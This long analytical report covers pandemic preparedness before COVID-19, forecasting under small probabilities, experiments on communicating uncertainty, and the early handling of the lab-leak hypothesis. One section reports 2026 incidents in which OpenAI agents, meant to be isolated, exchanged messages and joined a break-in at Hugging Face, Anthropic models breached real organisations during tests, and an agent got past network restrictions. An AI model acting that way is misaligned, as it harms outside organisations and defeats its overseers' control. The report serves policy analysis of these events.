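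The broadest warning was *A World at Risk*, which the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board published in September 2019. The WHO and the World Bank had convened the Board, whose 15 members were politicians, agency heads and experts. They wrote that a virus like the 1918 influenza could kill 50 to 80 million people. They asked every government to appoint a coordinator with authority over all departments, run regular exercises and budget for preparedness every year. They also asked the WHO for "intermediate triggers" that would start international action before it declared a full emergency.

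The Board estimated that preparing would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year. At $2, the worldwide cost would have been about $15 billion a year. The Board also cited a World Bank estimate that a pandemic like the one in 1918 would cost the world economy $3 trillion. If such a pandemic has a 2% chance of happening each year, the average loss is $60 billion a year, so the spending would pay for itself by preventing about a quarter of the economic damage, even without counting the lives saved.

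### What governments had done by January 2020

By July 2019, 59 countries had drawn up national plans for health emergencies, but none had fully financed its plan. The US government distributed about 85 million N95 masks from its stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never replaced most of them. Early in 2020, the stockpile held about 12 million usable N95 masks. HHS estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year, nearly 300 times as many.

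Britain's public inquiry heard that the government had completed only eight of the 22 Cygnus lessons, partly because it had moved staff to plan for a no-deal Brexit. In the United States, the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons of Crimson Contagion, according to HuffPost's summary of New York Times reporting. It had little time, since the last exercise was in August 2019 and the final report is dated January 2020. But HHS had designed the exercises around weaknesses it had already noticed in the 2009 pandemic and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks. The report's handling instructions told recipients to keep it in a locked container, and the public saw it only after a freedom of information request.

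In October 2019, the first Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second among 195 countries for their ability to handle an epidemic. They scored 83.5 and 77.9 out of 100, against an average of about 40. Both then had some of the highest death tolls in the rich world. In 2022, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators reported in The Lancet that neither this index nor similar ones predicted infection or fatality rates across 177 countries.

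Raw death counts are a poor test of the index, however, because high-scoring countries tend to have older populations and to record deaths more completely. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the index, adjusted for both in a 2023 study in BMJ Global Health. They found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality, though the United States did much worse than its score predicted. Laboratories and plans probably help, but a country can still wait too long to use them.

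### Why so little followed

Preparedness costs money now, but its benefits come at an unknown date. If a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of starting each year, the chance of one starting during a four-year term is about 8% (1 − 0.98⁴). A president who buys masks for such a pandemic therefore has about a 92% chance of leaving office before they are needed.

No law automatically provided emergency money either. HHS officials knew that they would need $10 billion as soon as scientists identified the virus, but President Trump did not sign the first emergency spending law, worth $8.3 billion, until 6 March 2020, about eight weeks after Chinese scientists published the genome.

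The World Bank had an automatic trigger but set it too high. Its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, a kind of insurance for poor countries, paid out once an outbreak met fixed criteria. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board had already complained that the criteria were too strict for the scheme to work. The facility allocated about $196 million for COVID-19 in late April 2020, nearly three months after the WHO declared an emergency. A trigger early enough to help will sometimes go off for outbreaks that fizzle out, and its designers have to accept that.

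Responsibility was also unclear. The Board found that countries too often named a leader only after a crisis had begun. In the Crimson Contagion exercise, the named leader had too little power, and HHS and the emergency management agency both briefed the White House, so officials were unsure whose version was authoritative. Many officials also remembered the mild influenza pandemic of 2009 as a false alarm.

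South Korea shows that governments can learn from a smaller disaster. An outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people there in 2015. The government then changed the law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and contained a second potential outbreak in 2018. Officials met test manufacturers on 27 January 2020, when the country had only four confirmed cases, and approved the first COVID-19 test eight days later. Unlike the American and British governments, South Korea's had recently experienced the kind of outbreak it was preparing for, including a delay in testing.

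### January to March 2020

| Date | What people knew or said | What markets and governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 24–26 January | 37% of Americans tell pollsters that they are very concerned about the virus spreading in their country | China has just sealed off Wuhan |
| 31 January | A Vox tweet asks whether this will be a deadly pandemic and answers "No" | The United States declares a health emergency and bars most foreigners coming from China |
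| 2 February | The New York Times reports that many leading specialists expect a pandemic | |
| 12 February | | The Dow Jones share index reaches a record high |
| 20 February | Expert forecasters see a 3% chance of 200,000 cases within a month | Share prices start to slip |
| 25 February | A CDC official warns that disruption to daily life "may be severe" | San Francisco declares an emergency |
| 26 February | Trump says that the 15 American cases will soon be "close to zero" | Canada's health minister advises people to stock up on food and medicine |
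| 9–13 March | The WHO begins to call the outbreak a pandemic | Italy locks down, and the United States declares a national emergency |
| 16–23 March | Imperial College publishes its worst case | American shares fall 12% in a day, and Britain moves from advice to a lockdown |

Ten days before the Dow peaked, specialists told the Times that they expected a pandemic, so the warning was available to investors. *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (Alexander, 2020) treats the record share prices and the 3% forecast as evidence that the scale of the pandemic was very hard to predict in mid-February. The forecast came from the "superforecasters" whom Philip Tetlock had identified by their results on earlier questions. They were wrong about this one, but events that a good forecaster gives a 3% chance should still happen about one time in 33.

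### Whether outsiders saw it first

On 4 February 2020, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told a friend worried about the new coronavirus that ordinary flu was a much greater risk. By late March, both of her parents had COVID-19. At the end of that month, he wrote in *On “armchair epidemiology”* that he should have trusted contrarians and technology investors on social media over the CDC. He listed Bill Gates, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the forum LessWrong, among the people worth listening to.

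Many of LessWrong's users call themselves rationalists and try to reason with explicit probabilities. They often say their community recognised the pandemic early, and some recall stocking up and cancelling gatherings around the start of February. In the forum's archive, however, the first posts on the virus are cautious, and worried ones become common only in the second half of February. The forum's best-known call to prepare appeared on 28 February, three days after the CDC's warning and two days after the Canadian minister's advice.

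Defenders answer that the archive does not include private preparations or warnings on other sites, some of which date from the last week of January. They also point to Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, who later credited rationalist writers with helping to change his mind about Britain's policy. His account is evidence that they had influence, but not that they were first. The January poll is weak evidence on the other side, since saying that you are very concerned requires no action, and many people in the same poll said it about Ebola and Zika.

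The rationalists seem to have been ahead of many newspapers and most politicians, but not of the specialists. Aaronson named experts who had been right early, including Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration, and noted that they were rarely in charge. One of his readers objected that counting only the contrarians who turned out to be right doesn't show how often contrarians are right.

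This record is not enough reason to trust the same community about AI, though some people use it that way, because members of that community disagree. Yudkowsky and Hanson are both on Aaronson's list, but Yudkowsky thinks that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, while Hanson thinks that people who fear big changes usually do harm by blocking them.

### Acting on a 10% chance

Alexander thinks the worst failure was in how people acted on their estimates. He surveyed a forum where many members had paid to have their brains frozen after death in the hope of revival. Frequent users put the chance that it would work at 12%, and a comparison group with no interest in the procedure put it at 15%. The groups differed in whether they thought a chance that small was worth acting on. He argues that in February 2020 the public, the press and many experts treated a disaster that probably wouldn't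 happen as one they could ignore. When people said there was no reason to panic because the country had only ten cases, it sounded to him like saying there was no reason to panic about an asteroid because it was still several weeks away.

He traces the habit partly to medicine, where doctors have learned from painful experience to assume that a treatment doesn't work until trials show that it does. That rule keeps useless drugs off the market, but in an outbreak it means waiting for proof that the disaster has arrived.

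Suppose that an uncontrolled epidemic would cost the United States $5 trillion in lives and lost output. At a 10% chance of one, spending $10 billion on masks, tests and vaccines is worthwhile if it prevents 2% of the loss. At the superforecasters' 3%, it has to prevent about 7% of the loss, which still seems achievable. Their 3% was the chance of a certain number of cases, not of a catastrophe, so the right figure to use was uncertain. Closing every school costs far more than $10 billion, and the same calculation might well show that it isn't worthwhile. Alexander's argument is therefore strong for buying supplies in February but weaker for the "tough measures" he also wanted at a 10 or 20% chance.

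Alexander credits Kelsey Piper, who wrote on 6 February that a nightmare pandemic was unlikely but possible, and urged people to prepare in a later article. Her prediction was wrong, but her advice was right. He also defends the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who in 2014 publicised a CDC projection of up to a million Ebola cases by the end of the year. About 30,000 people caught the disease, but Alexander doesn't count this against her, because her point was that it might happen and because alarms like hers may have helped to contain it. But if warners get credit whether or not the disaster comes, nobody can tell the good ones from the bad. The fair test is to record the probability given in each warning and see how often the events happen, which Piper's wording doesn't quite allow.

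Probabilities are also hard to take in emotionally. By late February Aaronson accepted that millions might die, but it took him several more weeks to act as if he believed it. On 9 March one of his readers reasoned that everyone would catch the virus and 1% would die, which meant 3 million American deaths. The total sounded crazy to the reader, who published a guess of 30,000 instead.

### The AI incidents of 2026

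The break-in at Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. It also found that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests.

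The companies reacted faster than most governments did in February 2020, even though pausing cost them money and delayed products. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. After another OpenAI agent got past network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that the company had shelved a release planned for October.

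But each company also decided for itself when to stop and restart. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the triggers in such companies' policies as clear but internal, with no shared plan for what happens if prevention fails. According to Mengesha, the policies firmly commit companies to halt when safeguards are missing. This is no longer true of Anthropic, which dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026 and now reserves the right to continue if it has no significant lead over competitors. OpenAI met its own trigger on 1 September, when it placed its GPT-6 Astra model at the highest level of cyber risk in its policy. The policy requires stronger safeguards at that level, and OpenAI began releasing the model two days later with its most dangerous abilities restricted.

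Existing law does more to make AI developers report than to make them stop. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but no test result obliges it to do so. Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on 29 September that covers internal controls and outside auditors. The speed limits that Amodei proposed in November would be a binding trigger for action if a legislature adopted them.

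An AI company that slows down bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit, as with pandemic preparation. Mengesha cites experiments in which players pay into a common fund to avoid a disaster. When they don't know how much will be enough, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and governments would file in advance what they would do in specified emergencies. Some might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act, though companies would have an obvious interest in writing vague plans.

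Two years before the attack, Wasil, Smith and colleagues had asked the American government for something similar in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), including set triggers, regular drills and a clear division of responsibility between agencies. They also wanted inspectors stationed inside AI companies, as in nuclear power stations. Amodei's offer to give outside evaluators employee-level access is similar, but a company can withdraw it. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", so someone is now responsible for the problem. In light of Crimson Contagion, one question is whether he can give other departments orders and spend money without waiting for Congress.

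Researchers at Chatham House, a London think tank, studied which past crises led to lasting international rules. They regard COVID-19 as the example to avoid, because governments argued over its origin, distrusted experts and could blame one another. The 2008 financial crisis led to more of these rules, since it hurt all the major economies at once and central banks and finance ministries already had the powers to respond.

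The July attack looks more like their third case, the WannaCry ransomware of 2017, which infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. The WannaCry attack led Britain to reorganise its cyber defences but changed little internationally, because no institution was responsible for making international changes. The United States and China did agree in late September to open a channel for AI incidents. To use it in an emergency, the two governments will need to agree beforehand on what counts as an incident, as nuclear regulators did with a common scale for accidents.

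## What experiments found about admitting uncertainty and revising advice

Anyone who warns early must decide how much doubt to admit, because the evidence is still incomplete. When the Surgeon General called masks "NOT effective" and the WHO tweeted that the virus was "NOT airborne", neither admitted any. Many communicators expect to lose the public if they sound unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) quotes a warning from the US National Academies that "as a rule, people dislike uncertainty". Randomised experiments have found this fear partly justified. How much trust speakers lose depends on how they word the doubt and whether the news later changes.

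### How a survey experiment works

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a message and compare their answers. The groups should be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a clear difference in their answers most likely comes from the message. Polls can't isolate the effect of one message in this way.

Researchers often report the gap between two groups as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between their averages in standard deviations. A *d* of about 0.2 is small, and 0.5 is medium. If one group's trust is higher by *d* = 0.2, a random member of that group will be more trusting than a random member of the other about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. At *d* = 0.5, it is about 64%.

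Most participants are paid members of online panels who read a few sentences, often about an imaginary announcement, and answer straight away. Someone who says she would get vaccinated may not do it. One sitting also can't reproduce a year in which officials change their advice several times.

### Ranges and vague words

In their first experiment, van der Bles and colleagues gave 1,122 people a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group read, for example, that an estimated 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The rest read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the figure was 4.52 without any mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The drop with the range was small enough to be chance,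 but the drop with the vague sentence was large (*d* = 0.75).

Three more online experiments tested different wordings. Halving or doubling the width of the range made little difference, perhaps because readers without context can't tell whether a range is wide. Adding a single word such as "estimated" or "around" didn't reduce trust, but it didn't make readers notice any uncertainty either. The researchers also tested figures on migration, a subject that divides Britons. People hostile to immigration trusted the figures less throughout, but they reacted to the range the same way as other people.

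The researchers then ran a test on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Some readers of an article on the labour market saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 people who answered the survey, those shown the range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist as much as the other readers did. This test was more realistic than an online panel, but the range was so narrow that few readers would have found it alarming.

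Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with COVID-19 figures in 12 countries between March and May 2020. The 10,519 participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the virus needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and others read the vague sentence instead. In a further study of 2,309 British adults that May, some read the current number of daily deaths and others read a projection for the coming week. The projection was 591 deaths a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081.

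The table gives the effect on trust compared with people who saw the figure alone. Negative numbers mean less trust.

| Test | How the message admitted doubt | Trust in the figure (*d*) | Trust in the source (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, four experiments combined | range | −0.15 | no clear change (−0.03) |
| | vague sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| van der Bles and colleagues, BBC News | range | no clear change | no clear change |
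| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | range | −0.11 | no clear change |
| | vague sentence | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| Kerr and colleagues, Britain | range | no clear change | no clear change |
| | vague sentence | −0.25 | no clear change |

In every comparison, giving a numerical range reduced trust less than a vague statement of uncertainty. This is probably because a range tells readers how far off the figure could be, while "somewhat higher or lower" leaves them to guess. Giving limits also makes a speaker sound as if she understands the problem.

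Someone who learns that a figure of 17% might really be 10% or 34% has good reason to rely on it less, so lower trust in a figure isn't necessarily a failure. An official has more to lose if people stop trusting her, but giving a range had no clear effect on trust in the source. Admitting uncertainty didn't make the figure or its source seem more trustworthy in either of Kerr and colleagues' studies, so any gain in trust would have to come later.

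### When later news contradicts the first message

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) tested how people respond when a vaccine turns out to be less effective than announced. In November 2020, 328 British adults were asked to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Half read a confident announcement that the vaccine was 60% effective, would significantly drive down infections and would allow the government to lift restrictions. The other half read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" drive down infections. Everyone then read that, according to the most reliable research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

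Before the bad news, the two groups were equally trusting and equally willing to get vaccinated, so the confident announcement had brought no benefit. Afterwards, trust and willingness fell in both groups, but they fell further among people who had read the confident version (*d* = 0.34 for each measure). That group ended up clearly less trusting of the representative and somewhat less willing to get vaccinated, though the difference in willingness (*d* = 0.20) could be due to chance.

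The sample was small, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.12 to 0.56. Participants were 71% female, and their average age was 35. The announcements also differed in several ways at once, so it is unclear from the study whether the range, the explanation or the more modest promises limited the damage. The 40% fell outside the range given in the cautious announcement, so that announcement was wrong too. It still did less damage, which suggests that openly admitting that data were missing helped.

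In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns ran a larger and cleaner test with 2,165 people in Britain on 22 December 2020. One group read that a vaccine was 90% effective. A second group also read that the true level was very likely between 83% and 97%, and a third got the range with an explanation of why trials can't be exact. All three groups then answered some questions about themselves before learning that the vaccine had proved 83% effective after a few months of use. Because all three saw the same central figure, any difference between them must come from the range or the explanation.

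The range didn't reduce willingness to have the vaccine at first. After the update, people who had seen it were 0.28 points more willing, on a scale from 0 to 6, than people who had seen only the 90% figure. They had already been 0.16 points more willing before the update, probably by chance, so a better measure is how much each person's willingness dropped. The drop was 0.12 points smaller for people who saw the range and 0.20 points smaller for those who also read the explanation. These effects are modest, but willingness fell by only 0.14 points on average across the whole experiment.

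People were also less surprised by the bad news when it fell within a range they had already seen. After the update, 30% of those who had seen the range said the vaccine was about as effective as they had expected, compared with 11% of those who had seen only the 90% figure.

The protection was weaker for side effects. Participants first read that 2 in 10,000 people would develop serious side effects, and some also saw a range of 1 to 6. They then read that the real rate was 6 in 10,000. Although this was three times the first figure, 36% of those who had not seen the range said it was about what they had expected. Stedtnitz and colleagues suggest that both numbers may have looked tiny. If so, people who are warned about rare dangers may not notice when the risk triples.

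### Why the order of messages matters

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why a range has to come first. Suppose a listener thinks there is an 80% chance that an official is careful with figures and a 20% chance that he is careless. He says a vaccine is 90% effective, and it turns out to be 83%. If he gave no range, she took the 90% as exact. She thinks a careful official would be that far out only 5% of the time, and a careless one 40% of the time. Her belief that he is careful therefore falls from 80% to

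(0.8 × 0.05) ÷ (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40) ≈ 33%.

If the official had said "between 83% and 97%", a listener would know that even a careful official's figure can end up at the bottom of the range. If she thinks this happens to careful officials 20% of the time, her belief that he is careful falls only to 67%. If he mentions the range only after the figure has dropped, it may sound like an excuse.

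The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner ran five survey experiments on more than 6,000 Americans in May and June 2020, reported in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020). Emphasising the uncertainty in COVID-19 projections reduced trust in some contexts, and downplaying it could raise support in the short term. But when the projections changed, that gain could shrink or trust in science could fall. In the British studies, by contrast, sounding confident had no benefit even at first. American politics may explain the difference. In the American experiments, criticism from Democratic politicians damaged trust more than criticism from Republicans.

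Admitting doubt is worthwhile if the chance that the news will change, multiplied by the trust saved when it does, exceeds the trust lost at the start. Van der Bles and colleagues found that a range lowered trust in the source by about 0.03 standard deviations and a vague sentence by 0.21. If admitting doubt saves 0.34, as in Batteux and colleagues' experiment, a range is worthwhile when the chance of contradiction is above about 9%, and a vague sentence only when it is above about 62%. These thresholds are only a rough guide because they combine studies with different messages. But early in an epidemic, the chance of contradiction is probably well above 9%; the CDC, for example, reversed its advice on masks within five weeks.

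The two-stage experiments varied the first message and then gave everyone the same bad news. They therefore show how to prepare people for a change of advice, but not how to announce one. For example, they can't settle whether officials should apologise, a recommendation that WHO member states refused to put in their guidelines.

### When candour lowers compliance

Officials sometimes have to admit bad news as well as uncertainty. Petersen, Bor and colleagues studied this in 2021 by describing imaginary vaccines, in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* reports more than 13,000 participants, half of them Danes and half Americans. Some read a plain description of a vaccine's drawbacks, for example that it was less effective than a flu vaccine. Others read vague reassurance, such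 as that it was "sufficiently effective".

Describing a vaccine's drawbacks plainly made people less willing to get vaccinated but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered their trust and made them more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. An official who is vague about the drawbacks therefore loses trust without gaining vaccinations, at least when people can tell that the message is vague. The comparison doesn't cover specific but false claims, which are a more tempting option.

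The lower willingness is a drawback if the official wants to persuade people, but not necessarily if the official wants to inform them. In an epidemic, even an official who mainly wants to inform has a reason to care about uptake, because each refusal may also put other people at risk.

Officials face a similar choice when the evidence itself is weak. A figure can be uncertain because the true value lies somewhere in a range, or because the studies behind it are poor. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, Schneider and colleagues report two randomised trials that used an infographic on whether eye protection helps against COVID-19. Readers found the infographic less trustworthy when it included a cue that the evidence was of low quality.

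*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* reports parallel trials in Norway and the United States. Participants who read that the evidence was uncertain, or who saw a margin of error, were less likely to say they would wear glasses for protection if cases surged. In Norway, a margin of error combined with a plain-language statement also made the information seem less trustworthy. The drop in trust was smaller in the United States and could have been due to chance. The researchers thought the weaker intention to wear glasses was logical, because people who are less sure a precaution works have less reason to take it.

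Officials can mislead people by exaggerating uncertainty, much as they can by hiding it. In a study that the University of Copenhagen (2026) described in May, some participants read a text about vaccination that stressed uncertainty where scientists broadly agree. They trusted the health authority less and were more likely to accept forms of science denial such as conspiracy theories. Lau Lilleholt Harpviken, one of the researchers, said that such emphasis can create doubt "out of proportion to the evidence".

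Many people say they want to be told about uncertainty when researchers ask them directly, though fewer than advocates of openness sometimes claim. In July 2020, Wegwarth, Wagner and colleagues had 2,011 German residents rank four messages about the pandemic for *Assessment of German Public Attitudes Toward Health Communications* (2020). The message with the most uncertainty, expressed in both words and numbers, came first for 32%, and another 22% preferred uncertainty in words only. But 25% chose a message that explicitly denied any uncertainty, and 21% chose one that didn't mention it. The researchers wrote that a majority wanted open communication of uncertainty, which is true only if it includes the people who preferred words alone.

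Germans who thought the government's restrictions were exaggerated were the most likely to say that the uncertain message would motivate them to comply (39%, compared with 34% of those who found the restrictions appropriate). This is encouraging because officials most need to reach sceptics, but people are poor judges of what will persuade them. In the Norwegian and American trials, admitting uncertainty made participants less likely to plan to take a precaution.

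A survey of people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines has the same weakness. Of the 763 who answered, almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, according to *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*. About 61% of those people felt that key information was missing, including about uncertainty and harms. They may be right, or they may have given a respectable reason for a view they already held. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, provide better evidence because they randomly assigned British participants to read either a persuasive or a balanced message about COVID-19 vaccines or nuclear power stations. The balanced messages included risks and uncertainties but seemed no less trustworthy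 than the persuasive ones.

Most of these results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Giving a range barely affects how people see the speaker, and it helps if the figure later changes. People are less likely to take a precaution when told that it has drawbacks or rests on weak evidence. Officials have little excuse for leaving out a range when that is all they have to disclose, but they may have to choose between being candid about a precaution's drawbacks or weak evidence and getting more people to take it.

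### Bengio's call to separate knowledge from extrapolation

On 21 September 2026, during the General Assembly in New York, a reporter asked members of the International Scientific Panel on AI, an independent body that advises the United Nations, about Coxon's warning. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the panel, answered that scientists should work out what they know and what they don't, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful" (The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*). The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa complained that people had long talked about AI risk as if either everyone would die or it didn't matter.

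Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, asked people to distinguish what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate". He thought shouting was a poor strategy because "someone else can also shout very loudly". He wanted a worldwide discussion that was open about both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks, and he later backed Tallinn's call for a moratorium.

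Bengio's distinction applies to the AI warnings in this report. Scientists know that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because investigators have reconstructed the attack. They are extrapolating when they predict that a later system will escape human control. Coxon and Hubinger separated the two by saying that today's models pose no risk of extinction. But the distinction helps only if it reaches readers, and many saw only the headline, whereas participants in the experiments read the whole message.

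The experiments also suggest that the hedges AI researchers use may not convey uncertainty. Readers didn't notice uncertainty when van der Bles and colleagues added the word "estimated" to a figure, so Shlegeris's "maybe 20%" may look like a plain 20%. Hubinger's ">10%" has a lower limit but no upper one, and neither figure expresses doubt as clearly as a range would.

A range might be harder to defend for AI, however. The 10% to 34% in Kerr and colleagues' first study came from peer-reviewed research on patients, whereas a range for the probability of extinction would come mostly from someone's judgement. It could worsen the problem Narayanan and Kapoor described, of a guess that looks like a measurement. Anyone giving such a range honestly would also have to say that it isn't based on a tested model. The trials on evidence quality suggest that this would make people trust the range less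 and might make them less willing to act on it. That would be reasonable, so the person giving the warning would have to accept having less influence for now.

Stedtnitz and colleagues report, from earlier reviews, that people react worst to uncertainty when experts disagree, and more mildly when the data are limited. In most of the successful experiments, the uncertainty came from limited data. Much of the uncertainty about AI comes from disagreement between specialists such as Hinton and LeCun, so admitting it may reduce trust more than giving a range for hospital admissions did.

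On the other hand, wide uncertainty need not weaken the case for precautions. Suppose someone thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, which averages to 10.5%. A precaution that costs a fiftieth of the loss is worth taking if the chance is above 2%, so she should take it even though one of her estimates is below that threshold. Someone warning of a risk can therefore admit to being very unsure and still argue for action, provided that listeners have some reason to take the higher estimate seriously.

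It is less clear whether admitting uncertainty would later protect people who warn about AI. Batteux and colleagues cite mixed results from other kinds of forecast. When people learned that a terrorist attack had happened, they found forecasters who had admitted uncertainty more credible and blamed them less. When unlikely geological events occurred, researchers found no evidence that admitting uncertainty made a difference. In both cases, something happened that the forecasters had not treated as certain. Most people who warn about AI are more likely to see a predicted date pass without the event happening.

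None of the trials described here tested warnings about AI. Participants read about vaccines, deaths, jobs, migrants and tigers, most of which can be counted. But the two-stage design would suit AI well. Researchers could give one group a single estimate, such as a 20% chance of severe disruption within a year, give a second group a range, and give a third group the range with an explanation that it rests on judgement. They could then tell everyone that the year had passed without severe disruption, and ask whom they would believe next time.

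## The early dismissal of the laboratory-leak hypothesis

The experiments on vaccine announcements suggest that sounding certain can backfire when the news changes. In early 2020 prominent scientists sounded certain about where COVID-19 came from, but almost seven years later nobody has settled the question. The laboratory-leak hypothesis is the claim that the virus, SARS-CoV-2, first infected people through research activity in Wuhan. The main alternative is that people first caught it from an animal outside a laboratory.

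### The evidence for each origin

Those who favour an animal origin point out that earlier coronaviruses reached people through animals, SARS through civets and MERS through camels. Many early COVID-19 patients had links to Wuhan's Huanan market, which sold live wild animals, and many of the others lived nearby. But no animal at the market tested positive, and the closest known bat viruses are too different to be the direct source, according to the WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). Those who suspect a laboratory note that the outbreak began in the same city as the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a leading centre for research on bat coronaviruses. The virus also has a furin cleavage site, which helps it infect human cells. Its closest known relatives lack one, and researchers have inserted such sites into other coronaviruses. But nobody has shown that a laboratory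 held the virus or a close ancestor before the outbreak, and China has refused to release records that might show whether one did.

People use "lab leak" for several claims. A researcher might have caught a natural virus while sampling bats, or a natural virus might have escaped from storage. Scientists might have altered a virus that then escaped. Some people claimed that China had built the virus as a weapon. American intelligence agencies unanimously reject the weapon claim, and almost all reject genetic engineering, but neither finding rules out a lab accident involving a natural virus.

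### The Lancet statement

On 19 February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in The Lancet supporting their colleagues in China. They wrote that they "strongly condemn conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". This wording covered the possibility of a laboratory accident as well as claims that the virus was a weapon. An accident can happen without a conspiracy, although hiding it might require one. Such an accident had happened in 2004, when researchers at a Beijing laboratory caught SARS at work and the infection spread to people outside.

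The signatories declared no competing interests. One of them, Peter Daszak, ran EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that had passed American grant money for coronavirus research to the Wuhan institute. Emails released later that year showed that he had drafted the statement. He had also suggested that neither he nor Ralph Baric, an American virologist who had worked with the institute, should sign it, to give it "some distance from us". Baric did not sign, but Daszak did. The Lancet published a fuller account of Daszak's interests in June 2021, sixteen months after the statement.

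Daszak's defence, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Resurrecting a discredited theory on COVID's origin, DOJ indicts an ex-Fauci aide* (2026), is that science depends on collaboration, so everyone is connected and it is easy to make those connections look sinister. He has a point, since few people understood bat coronaviruses better than the Wuhan institute's partners, but that is also why readers needed to know about the connections.

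### "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2"

A scientific paper persuaded reporters more than the statement did. On 31 January 2020 Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research in California, told Fauci that parts of the virus's genome looked possibly engineered, and that some of his colleagues suspected the same. Jeremy Farrar, then head of the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, arranged a conference call for the next day. That night Andersen wrote to his future co-authors that a laboratory escape was "so friggin' likely" because researchers were already doing this type of work, as Hart reports in *Nobody Needed a Bribe*, a newsletter post hostile to the health agencies.

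On 2 February one of those co-authors, Andrew Rambaut of the University of Edinburgh, wrote that without evidence of deliberate engineering nobody could tell natural evolution from an escape. He also worried about the consequences of accusing Chinese researchers of an accident. Lyons-Weiler quotes these exchanges in another partisan newsletter, *Names Missing from the COVID “Proximal Origins” Paper*, but concedes that they include no sentence that Fauci wrote for the paper.

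Andersen, Rambaut and three colleagues published "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2" in Nature Medicine on 17 March. They rejected deliberate manipulation but wrote that it was "currently impossible to prove or disprove" the other theories they described, including that the virus had adapted while researchers were growing it in a laboratory. In the next sentence, added in revision, they said they did not believe that "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". Fauci cited the paper at a White House briefing in April.

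Suppose, for illustration, that a virologist puts the chance of an animal origin at 80%, an escaped natural virus at 12% and an escaped engineered virus at 8%. She then studies the genome and finds it ten times less likely under engineering than under either of the other explanations. Her estimate for engineering falls to about 1%, while the animal origin rises to 86% and the escaped natural virus to 13%. The genome is good evidence against engineering but not against the accidental escape of a natural virus, which was Rambaut's point.

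Andersen says he changed his mind when new evidence came in, as scientists should. For example, researchers found that coronaviruses from pangolins also had a feature that had worried him. But a month after publication he told his co-authors that he was still not fully convinced that no laboratory culture had been involved, according to messages that House investigators released in 2023. What he said in private therefore differed from what he said in public.

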